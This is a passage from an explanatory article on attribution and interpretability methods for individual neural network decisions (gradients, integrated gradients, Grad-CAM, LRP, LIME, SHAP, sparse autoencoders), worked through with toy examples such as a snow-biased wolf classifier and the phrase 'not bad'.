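# Explaining and debugging individual neural network decisions: saliency, attribution and circuit tracing, and their limits at scale

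## What does it mean to explain one decision of a neural network?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers. A training procedure, rather than a person, adjusts these numbers until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. An engineer can therefore print out every number in a network and still not know why the network called one particular photograph a wolf.

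Researchers have built two main kinds of tool for such questions. Feature attribution gives each part of the input, or each part inside the network, a score for how much it contributed to one output. A saliency map shows these scores as highlighting over an image or text. Circuit tracing follows the computation from the input through the network's internal parts to the output. Engineers use both for debugging, for instance when they suspect that a classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them.

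### From pixels to a score

A network works in layers of simple arithmetic. The input arrives as a list of numbers, which for a photograph are the brightness values of its pixels. Each unit of the first layer, a neuron, multiplies every input number by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a bent function. A classic choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone:

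a = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result a is the neuron's activation on this input. Each later layer does the same arithmetic on the activations of the layer before it. Most of the difficulty in this field comes from the nonlinear function inside each neuron. Without it, the whole network would reduce to one large weighted sum, and explaining a decision would be trivial because each pixel would contribute its weight times its value.

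The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. For classifiers with several classes, Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain the logit. A probability also depends on the logits of the other classes, so "wolf" can become more probable just because the logit for "husky" fell.

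The other tool is the gradient. For each input number, it gives the rate at which the logit would change if that number changed slightly and all the others stayed fixed. Training also uses gradients, but takes them with respect to the weights, to find which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error. To explain a decision, investigators hold the weights fixed and take the gradient with respect to the input.

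### What "mattered" can mean

"Which pixels mattered?" sounds like one question about the wolf photograph. It is several, and a toy classifier is enough to pull them apart. Suppose the wolf logit S depends on only three things, each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present): snow on the left of the picture (L), snow on the right (R) and a pointed muzzle (M). The rule is

S = 4 · min(L + R, 1) + M

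Snow on either side earns the full four points, and further snow adds nothing. The photograph has all three, so its score is 5.

| Part of the picture | Slope of the score at this picture | Drop when this part alone disappears | Contribution compared with a blank picture | Contribution compared with an empty snowfield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, left | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Snow, right | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
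| Muzzle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient shows which small changes would alter the score. The picture has twice as much snow as the rule needs, so a little more or less makes no difference. The gradient for snow is therefore zero, and a gradient map would highlight only the muzzle. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) raises this objection to plain gradients. A function can rise as an input increases and then flatten, so the gradient for that input is zero even though the input raised the output.

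Removing a part is a different experiment, and its result depends on how much the investigator removes at a time. If the investigator erases the snow on just the left or just the right, the score stays at 5, because the remaining snow still adds four points. Erasing the snow on both sides lowers the score to 1.

To measure contributions, we choose a baseline, a reference input that stands for "nothing there", and divide the difference in score between the photograph and the baseline among the photograph's parts. Suppose the baseline is a blank picture and the photograph fades in from it, with all three parts changing at the same rate. The slope of the score for each side of the snow is 4 during the first half of the fade and zero after that, so each side contributes 2. The muzzle contributes 1, which brings the total to 5 points. If the baseline is an empty snowfield instead, only the muzzle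 is new, so the snow contributes nothing. Both baselines are valid. The blank picture is suited to explaining why the score is high at all, and the snowfield to explaining what the animal added.

Slopes and contributions can disagree even when the function is linear. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a forecast of future capital from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. An extra dollar adds $1.05 to the final capital if it goes into the first investment and $10 if it goes into the second. But if someone invests $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the final capital and the second contributes $10,000. Ancona and colleagues call the slopes "local" attribution and the contributions "global" attribution, which is slightly confusing,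 since both describe a single input.

So an attribution score means little until one knows what is being compared. Sarpong and Commey write, "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." To measure the effect of removing part of an image, someone has to choose what replaces it, such as black pixels, blurred pixels or pixels from another photograph, and different choices give different maps.

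What the network uses can also differ from what is true of wolves. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines several separate senses in which an input can be irrelevant, among them that the function does not depend on it, that it carries no statistical information about the outcome, and that changing it would not change the outcome in the world. The toy classifier's score depends on snow, and snow may well go together with wolves in the training photographs, but putting snow behind a husky does not turn the husky into a wolf. A signal that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task is called a spurious cue.

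### Inside a transformer

Scores over pixels or words don't show how the network combined those inputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that input attribution can show that a region influenced the output without showing how the network represents that region or uses it from layer to layer. To study that, investigators attribute the output to the network's internal parts, which in current language models are the parts of a transformer.

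A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, which leaves out some rescaling steps, layer ℓ does this:

h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

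h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step moves information between positions. To continue "The keys to the cabinet", a model has to choose between "is" and "are", and the plural subject, "keys", is three words before "cabinet". An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head computes how well the current position matches each earlier one, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and copies a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current one. The MLP step ("multi-layer perceptron", a small network of the kind described above) then processes each position separately. After the last layer, a final multiplication turns the vector at the final position into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

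The final vector is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) builds its analysis on this additive structure, which lets us split the logit for "are" into a piece from each attention head and each MLP. These pieces are only direct contributions, and a head can also affect the logit by changing the input to a later MLP. For a language model, "one decision" usually means one next token. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods for tracing circuits explain a single token, and that behaviour that unfolds over a long answer remains hard to summarise.

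### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

Neurons often stand for more than one concept, so a list of the active ones may not explain a decision. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single neuron that fires for city names in one text, a date format in another, and fragments of program code in a third. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If neuron 512 is polysemantic, the statement "neuron 512 contributed 0.8 to the logit" explains little about the decision.

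The superposition hypothesis is the leading explanation of why this happens. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored it in small ReLU networks trained on synthetic data. The hypothesis holds that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a direction in the space of activations that tends to represent one recognisable concept. For instance, three features fit into a layer of two neurons if their directions lie 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along either of the other directions gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. When two are active together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. The packing therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur at once. It also makes each neuron's activation depend on at least two of the three features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) compares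 such a network to a compressed version of a larger one in which every neuron represents a single concept. Superposition remains a hypothesis, and researchers dispute how much individual neurons really mix concepts.

If the hypothesis is roughly right, the features should be recoverable, and this is the job of a sparse autoencoder. It is a second, separate network, trained to rewrite the activations h of the network under study as a few active features out of a very large set:

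z = σ(W_in·h + b), ĥ = W_out·z

Here σ is again a bent function, z is a list much longer than h, and each column of W_out is the direction of one candidate feature. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The squared term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the other term penalises large entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero. Afterwards researchers, or language models working for them, look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label such as "snow". (A transcoder is a close relative that imitates a layer's computation, from its input to its output.)

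The results are useful but imperfect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 test in which researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the reconstructions of an autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4's predictions became as bad as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the features had missed a good deal. The feature a debugger needs may also be absent. Autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat text had one. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues were still warning that many extracted features may be illusory or play no causal role.

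### One answer or the whole model

Sharkey and colleagues separate research on why a model made a particular decision from research on how it solves a general class of problems. The difference is easy to overlook after finding a good explanation of one case. In the toy classifier, snow accounts for four of the five points on this photograph. On a photograph taken in summer, it accounts for none, and the muzzle determines the classification. Showing that this picture scored high because of snow therefore doesn't establish that the network recognises wolves by snow in general, which would take many pictures to support.

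### Faithful and plausible explanations

The toy classifier's gradient map highlights only the muzzle, which is badly misleading about where the score came from. A zoologist would probably still like the map, because it looks like good reasoning about wolves.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave this problem its standard vocabulary. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. They argue that human judges can measure only plausibility, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Nor does an explanation have to be faithful to improve users' decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn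 to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's computation. They worry about cases like a judge reading a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

This confusion is especially harmful in debugging, because a faithful explanation of a faulty model should look wrong. When a map highlights snow, an observer cannot tell by looking whether the classifier or the map is at fault. Ancona and colleagues made this point in 2017, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, since researchers can only test it through proxies that rest on different assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg suggested treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model loses something, so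 the practical question is whether it is faithful enough for its intended use on this kind of input.

### What a debugger needs

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as having knowledge that lets people predict the network's behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. For someone debugging the network, that means locating the fault, predicting what a repair would do, and checking that the repair did it.

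In the wolf example, the fault is that the network adds four points for snow. An explanation that identifies this fault makes testable predictions. Covering the snow on both sides should lower this photograph's score to 1. A husky on snow should score at least 4, whatever its muzzle looks like. After retraining with many photographs of huskies in snow and wolves on grass, snow should stop raising the score, and the network should still recognise wolves. This needs to be checked on new photographs, because the retrained network may have learned another cue, such as the grass. Someone who had covered only one side at a time would have seen no change in the score and wrongly concluded that the snow didn't matter.

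Barez and colleagues stress that engineers may not be able to reliably control a behaviour by changing the internal mechanism behind it, even after experiments confirm that the mechanism plays a causal role. One reason they cite is the hydra effect, in which other parts of a network make up for a part that an experimenter has switched off.

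## How do gradients show which parts of the input mattered?

Scoring the pixels of the wolf photograph takes the least computation with gradients. A forward pass computes the wolf logit from the pixels. A backward pass then works back through the layers, multiplying slopes, to get the logit's slope with respect to every pixel at once. Standard training software can do this. But a slope isn't a contribution, as the toy classifier showed, and much of the work on gradient methods tries to estimate contributions from slopes.

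### From slopes to contributions

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, S = w·x + b, where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but close to one particular image x₀ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient:

w = ∂S/∂x, taken at x₀

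A colour pixel has three slopes, for red, green and blue, and the map shows the largest absolute value of the three. A high score means a tiny change to the pixel would raise or lower the logit a lot. Computing the map takes one forward and one backward pass.

Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, and entered boxes drawn from the maps in the 2013 ImageNet competition for locating objects. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but they had trained their network only on image labels, not on positions. So the maps do contain some information about where objects are. Locating objects well isn't evidence that a map is faithful to the network, though, since a faithful map of the snow-based wolf classifier would highlight the snow and do badly in this competition.

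The maps also look noisy, and they miss inputs whose effect has levelled off, like the snow in the toy classifier. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* illustrates this levelling off, called saturation, with a network of one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises with slope 1 until x = 1, then stays at 1. Moving from a baseline of 0 to the actual input of 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is 0, so the plain gradient map assigns the input a score of 0.

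A simple change is to multiply each slope by the input value:

score = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. For a linear function the estimate is exact, and it gives the $105,000 and $10,000 in the investment example. It takes the same amount of computation as before, and the score now reflects the input's sign and strength. But it doesn't solve the saturation problem, as *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) points out. In the saturation example, it gives 2 × 0 = 0.

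Multiplying the gradient by the input also makes maps look better than they are. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) warns that some of the extra sharpness may come from edges in the photograph. And if the software stores black as 0, the product is 0 at every black pixel, so the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, however much the network relies on the ball.

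Smilkov and colleagues were mainly after the noise. They changed an image by too little for a person to see, and the slopes for a single pixel swung sharply while the classification stayed correct. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image n times, compute a gradient map for each noisy copy, and average the maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + noise)

Noise of 10–20% of the pixel range worked well, and the maps hardly changed beyond about 50 copies. Using 50 copies takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes, and the score is the average slope in a neighbourhood of the image. It is less clear whether the smoother map is more faithful. Smilkov and colleagues had no known answers to check the maps against, so they compared methods by looking at 200 images. They acknowledged that scattered pixels might really be central to the network's decision.

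Averaging nearby slopes does little to fix saturation either. If x ranges from 0 to 2, noise of 10% of that range has a standard deviation of 0.2, so a sample centered on x = 2 would have to fall five standard deviations to reach the sloping part of the function.

### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution* solves the problem by collecting slopes along the whole way from the baseline x′ to the input x:

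IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average slope for input i along the path from the baseline to the actual input, as in the wolf photograph example. In the one-input example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so the average is ½. The input changes by 2, so its score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full change in the output.

In practice, a program averages the gradients at evenly spaced points. The example comes out at 0.8 with 5 points and 0.96 with 25. *Axiomatic Attribution* found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Each point requires a forward and a backward pass.

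The scores have a useful property called completeness. They add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input:

Σ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

Adding up the scores checks the arithmetic, because if the total is off, the program needs to use more points. Each score can also be read as a share of the network's prediction score. For a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a protein, *Axiomatic Attribution* reported that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs −3%.

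Completeness fixes the total attribution but leaves open how it is divided among the inputs. Take the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. On the straight path x₁ is always the smaller input after the baseline, so it gets all the credit. If we instead raise x₁ first and then x₂, the output changes only while x₂ is rising, so x₂ gets all the credit. Both attributions satisfy completeness. The argument for the straight path is that it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two inputs that play the same role and have the same values.

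*Axiomatic Attribution* also requires implementation invariance, meaning that two networks that give the same output for every input should get the same attributions. Two training runs can end with different weights that compute the same function, and the explanation shouldn't depend on which run was used. Gradients have this property because they depend only on the function. Integrated gradients inherits it, and so does SmoothGrad, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). I would qualify this only for people who want to know how a network computes its answer, since they are studying the implementation itself.

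### The choice of baseline

Because of the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), a pixel scores zero if it has the same value in the baseline as in the image. With a black baseline, every black pixel therefore scores zero, which is the same problem as with the black ball.

Suppose a classifier recognises dark balls by computing the contrast S = b − c, where b is the brightness of the background and c is the brightness of the ball. For a photograph of a black ball on a white background, b = 1, c = 0 and S = 1. With a black baseline, the background gets an attribution of 1 and the ball gets 0. With a white baseline, the ball gets 1 and the background gets 0. With a mid-grey baseline, each gets one half.

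*Axiomatic Attribution* recommends a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal, and mentions the black image as a natural choice. In this example all three baselines are blank and score exactly zero, so they meet these criteria equally well. Sarpong and Commey list other common options, including the average of the data, a blurred copy of the image, and averaging the results over many training examples. Averaging spares the investigator from picking one baseline, but it is still a choice. Here, averaging the results for the black and white images gives the same half-and-half split as using the grey image. Running at least two baselines is worthwhile for dark objects.

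### Grad-CAM

Pixel-level maps can also fail to distinguish between classes. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) apply guided backpropagation, a popular way of sharpening gradient maps, to a photograph of a cat and a dog. It produces nearly the same map for "cat" as for "dog". Their method stops the backward pass earlier, at the last convolutional layer.

A convolutional layer slides small patterns of weights across the image. Each pattern k produces a grid Aᵏ of activations, which shows where it matched. By the last such layer the patterns tend to respond to things like parts of objects, and the grid still preserves their rough positions. Grad-CAM averages the slope of the class logit y over all Z cells of each grid, uses the averages as weights, and adds up the grids:

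αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

A cell's score is roughly the amount of evidence for the class at that location. The ReLU removes evidence against the class, which often belongs to another object. Computing the map takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. On the same network, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM missed the object in 56.5% of cases when judged on the top prediction, compared with 61.1% for plain gradient maps.

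Grad-CAM's map is coarse. The grids in this network have 14 × 14 cells, so on an image 224 pixels wide each cell covers a square of 16 × 16 pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues recover detail by multiplying the map by the output of guided backpropagation, but guided backpropagation later failed tests that randomise a network's weights. Grad-CAM also relies on slopes at the actual image. If the image contains more snow than the wolf classification requires, the slopes for the snow patterns can be zero, and Grad-CAM will leave out the snow, as the plain map did.

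### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is older than integrated gradients and sends the score itself backwards, rather than a slope. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total "relevance" to stay the same in every layer, from the output down to the pixels. Neuron k divides its relevance Rₖ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one supplied:

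Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to k. If k has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 4 and −1, they receive 8 and −2, which still sum to 6. Each neuron adds up the relevance it receives and distributes it to its own inputs in the same way. At the pixels, a positive score is evidence for the class and a negative score is evidence against it. The method takes one forward pass and one backward sweep, so it needs far less computation than integrated gradients.

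Bach and colleagues show that scores can satisfy conservation without being meaningful. For example, dividing a linear classifier's output in proportion to the absolute size of each term would preserve the total, but every pixel would count as evidence for the class whenever the output is positive.

Shrikumar and colleagues proved that in ReLU networks, the basic LRP rule reduces to gradient times input, provided the denominators include each neuron's constant term b. When relevance passes through two layers, the activation between them appears in both a numerator and a denominator, so it cancels. This leaves the input activation times the product of the weights, and that product is the gradient. So in the saturation example, the basic rule also gives the input 0 and assigns the relevance to the constant term. Users of LRP have since developed other rules for different kinds of layers.

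Transformers need such rules because attention multiplies activations together. AttnLRP, a version for transformers, splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), programmers can implement it as gradient times input with a modified backward pass through the non-linear parts.

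*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the equal split breaks implementation invariance, using the example y = x₁x₂x₃ with x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 and x₃ = 4. If the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, the output of 24 splits into 12 for x₃ and 12 for x₁x₂, which then splits into 6 each for x₁ and x₂. If it computes x₁(x₂x₃), x₁ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives each input 8 with either bracketing.

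You et al. also compared LRP variants on BERT, an older language model, by checking how closely each variant's scores matched the effect of removing each word. A simpler variant that treats the attention weights as constants matched better than AttnLRP, although AttnLRP had done better on other measures.

### From pixels to tokens

A token can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel can, so for language models investigators take gradients with respect to the token's embedding, the vector that represents it. This gives hundreds or thousands of slopes per token. To get one score, they can take the Euclidean norm of the slopes, which corresponds to the plain gradient map, or multiply each slope by the matching entry of the embedding and add up the results.

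Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, generalise the first option:

influence of token t = ‖vᵀJₜ‖

Jₜ is the matrix of derivatives of the model's final vector with respect to the embedding of token t, and v is a direction that selects what to explain, such as the logit of a particular next word, the model's confidence, or the change that would most affect its whole list of probabilities. One backward pass scores all the tokens. In one example it took 0.027 seconds, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward pass. In a small Llama model, Liu and colleagues traced the prediction that a person was "liberal" to the word "Columbia", and the prediction of "conservative" to "the South".

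These are still local slopes. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik and Bastian, 2026) adds second derivatives, which measure how the slopes change. Second derivatives can pick up interactions between words, but they are also zero on a completely flat stretch like the one in the saturation example. HETA also measures how much information the prediction loses when a token is masked, which doesn't depend on the local slope.

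The baseline problem with integrated gradients recurs for text. *Axiomatic Attribution* recommended an embedding of all zeros, on the grounds that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that models that write one token at a time never learn to treat zeros or padding as missing information. Its own diffusion language model learns by filling in masked tokens, so the mask token gives it a baseline it has seen in training, which most language models lack.

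It is unclear how much this matters in practice. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer models, found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried. Liu and colleagues found that their own scores beat the best older gradient method in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and that integrated gradients was clearly ahead in only one. The two studies used different models and tests, so I don't think they show which method is best.

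### Attention weights as explanations

Attention weights, which the forward pass already computes, could be used instead of gradients, but a weight measures only how much a head copies from a position, not what it copies. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on a comma and 0.1 on "not". If the comma's vector has a length of 0.01 and that of "not" has a length of 5, the comma adds a vector of length 0.009 to the mixture and "not" adds one of length 0.5.

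You and colleagues add that attention-only methods leave out the MLPs and the residual stream, and they cite earlier work in which transformers performed surprisingly well with fixed attention patterns in place of learned ones. However, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) tested raw attention from the last layer of a Llama and a Mistral model and found it about as good as the gradient methods at finding words that suffice for a prediction. It was about as good as random scores at finding words whose removal changes the prediction, but on one of the two models the gradient methods hardly beat random scores either.

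Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, combines the two kinds of information, much as Grad-CAM combines activations with slopes. For each entry c of a layer's attention output, it takes the slope w_c of the next token's logit. Token i then gets

Hᵢ = ReLU(Σ_c w_c · λᵢ · vᵢ_c)

where λᵢ is a softened attention weight and vᵢ is the vector that the head copies from token i. A token scores high only if the layer attends to it, copies something from it, and the logit responds to what it copies. The method adds up the scores over several layers and repeats the calculation for each new token. In a negative film review it highlighted the phrase "very little positive", where other methods tended to pick out "positive" alone. No method came out on top in all of Huang and Chan's tests.

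### Answers longer than one token

Attributing a whole answer requires a single number to differentiate. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the log-probability of the full answer, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. It is also common to attribute each generated token separately and add up the scores each prompt token receives.

Walker and Ewetz (2025) object in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that the second approach misses the prompt's influence through words the model has already written. Suppose a prompt asks for the price of three apples at $2 each plus $1 delivery, and the model writes "6" and then the answer "7". The "7" might depend 80% on the "6" and 20% on the delivery charge. If we count only direct scores on the prompt, we attribute the answer entirely to the delivery charge. Walker and Ewetz pass the 80% back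 to whatever produced the "6". If that was "three" and "$2" in equal parts, each gets 40%, and the delivery charge keeps its 20%.

The method produces a network of tokens called an attribution graph. Attribution graphs usually show a model's internal features, but this one contains only tokens from the prompt and the answer. To keep the sums stable, the method sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to add up to one. It therefore can't show that a token in the prompt made an answer less likely. It also assumes that influence passes from token to token in fixed proportions, which isn't necessarily true in a transformer.

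## What is learned by removing or changing parts of the input?

An investigator can change the input, run the network again and see how the output changes, instead of computing slopes. This takes only forward passes, so it works on any model that accepts queries, including commercial ones whose owners keep the weights secret. It also measures the effect of large changes directly. The investigator still has to decide which changes to make and how to turn the results into one score for each part of the input.

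### Covering part of an image

The simplest method is occlusion, which means covering part of the input. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Where the probability drops, the square is hiding something the classifier relies on. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" fall sharply, and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball".

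In a photograph of a car, the most strongly activated feature in the last convolutional layer responded to the lettering on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. So a strong activation doesn't mean the output depends on it.

Each position of the square requires one forward pass, so a 14 × 14 grid requires 196. The size of the square also affects the result, because a small one will miss evidence that appears twice, like the snow in the wolf photograph.

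### Removing one word at a time

Text makes it easier to see what happens when parts depend on each other. Suppose a sentiment model gives these scores to the phrase "not bad" and its fragments:

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| "not" | −1 |
| "bad" | −3 |
| "not bad" | +2 |

Leave-one-out attribution measures how much the model's score drops when each word is removed. Removing "not" from the full phrase lowers the score from 2 to −3, so "not" gets 5. Removing "bad" lowers it to −1, so "bad" gets 3. These attributions add up to 8, although the full phrase scores only 2.

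To see why, we can write the four scores as a formula in which each word is 1 if present and 0 if absent:

S = −1 · not − 3 · bad + 6 · not · bad

The last term is an interaction that counts only when both words are present. Removing either word removes the whole term, so leave-one-out credits the full 6 points to each word, giving the words scores of −1 + 6 = 5 and −3 + 6 = 3.

### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", removes several parts at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that also contains the well-known husky and wolf study, first divide the input into parts a person can recognise. For text these are words, and for images they are patches of similar pixels. The program then creates thousands of altered versions, each with a random selection of parts missing, and runs the model on all of them. Each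 version z gets a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original x:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Finally the program fits a linear model g to the results by minimising

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where f is the model under study and g may use at most K parts. The coefficients of g are the attribution scores.

"Not bad" has only four versions. If the full phrase has weight 1, each single word ½ and the empty text ¼, the best fit gives "not" a score of 3 and "bad" a score of 1. With equal weights, the scores are 2 and 0. As the weight of the empty text approaches zero, they approach 5 and 3, the same as leave-one-out. The scores therefore depend on how the user defines "close", and the method provides no way to tell which definition is right.

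The linear model may also fit badly. With equal weights, it misses each of the four scores by 1.5. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring the fit on the altered versions and showing it to the user. They also point out that the choice of parts can rule out the true explanation. For example, a list of image patches can't show that a classifier calls photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone.

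LIME's random sampling adds some noise to its scores, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in them. More samples reduce the noise but take longer. In 2016, LIME took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Google's Inception image network.

### Shapley values and SHAP

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) objected that LIME's weights were guesswork. Their method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, from a 1953 game theory paper on dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP derives its scores from conditions that a fair division should meet.

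We start with nothing, add the parts one at a time, and record how much each part changes the score. Because the change depends on which parts are already there, we repeat this for every possible order and average each part's changes. If "not" comes first, it changes the score from 0 to −1. If it comes after "bad", it changes the score from −3 to 2, a rise of 5. The average of −1 and 5 is 2. For "bad", the changes are −3 and 3, which average to 0.

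For n parts, with v(S) as the model's score when only the parts in S are present, the Shapley value of part i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee show that, among explanations that add up one score per part, only this one meets three conditions:

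- Local accuracy: the scores, together with the score for the empty input, add up to the model's actual output. This is the completeness property of integrated gradients.
- Missingness: a part that is absent from the input gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before, whichever other parts are present, that part's score doesn't fall.

Leave-one-out breaks the first condition, since 5 + 3 isn't 2. LIME can break it too. With the weights 1, ½ and ¼, its linear model predicts 1.33 for "not bad" instead of 2. However, the proof starts from a given v, so it doesn't determine what the model's score "without" a word should be.

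### Two correct answers about "not bad"

Leave-one-out is the right method for finding out what happens when a word is deleted. Deleting "not" lowers the score by 5. Shapley values are the right method for dividing the phrase's 2 points between its words. They split the 6-point interaction equally, so "not" gets −1 + 3 = 2 and the other word gets −3 + 3 = 0.

Either pair of numbers can mislead. The Shapley value of 0 suggests that "bad" has no effect, even though deleting it lowers the score by 3. The leave-one-out scores make "bad" look like praise, even though it scores −3 by itself. Adding a third number, 6 for the pair, removes the ambiguity. But a 300-word review contains 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples, so testing them all isn't practical.

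Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, found that when a group of words interacts, the smaller groups within it usually do too. To find the few interactions that matter, their program masks random subsets of the input, records the model's outputs, and trains a set of small decision trees to predict them. Decision trees learn this nested structure well, and the program reads the strongest interactions off the trees.

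Butler and colleagues measure an explanation's faithfulness by how well it predicts the model's output on masked inputs. They score this with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. On "not bad", adding up Shapley values gives an R² of −0.38, which is worse than guessing the average. The best linear fit reaches 0.31, and including the interaction between the two words gives 1. Across four datasets with dozens to hundreds of parts per input, ProxySPEX was about 15–25% more faithful than a linear fit. ProxySPEX still takes a lot of computation, as a 256-word review uses 16,384 runs of the model at the largest budget they tested.

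### Approximating Shapley values

Computing exact Shapley values can require running the model on every subset of the input's parts. This takes 4 runs for 2 words, about a million for 20, and more than anyone could ever carry out for 300.

One way to reduce the number of runs is to sample orders at random. Each order of 20 words takes at most 21 runs, so 100 orders take about 2,000. The resulting scores are estimates. For "not", each order gives either −1 or 5, so an average over 100 random orders would typically be off by about 0.3.

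Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, instead fits a linear model as LIME does, but with weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values:

π(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)]

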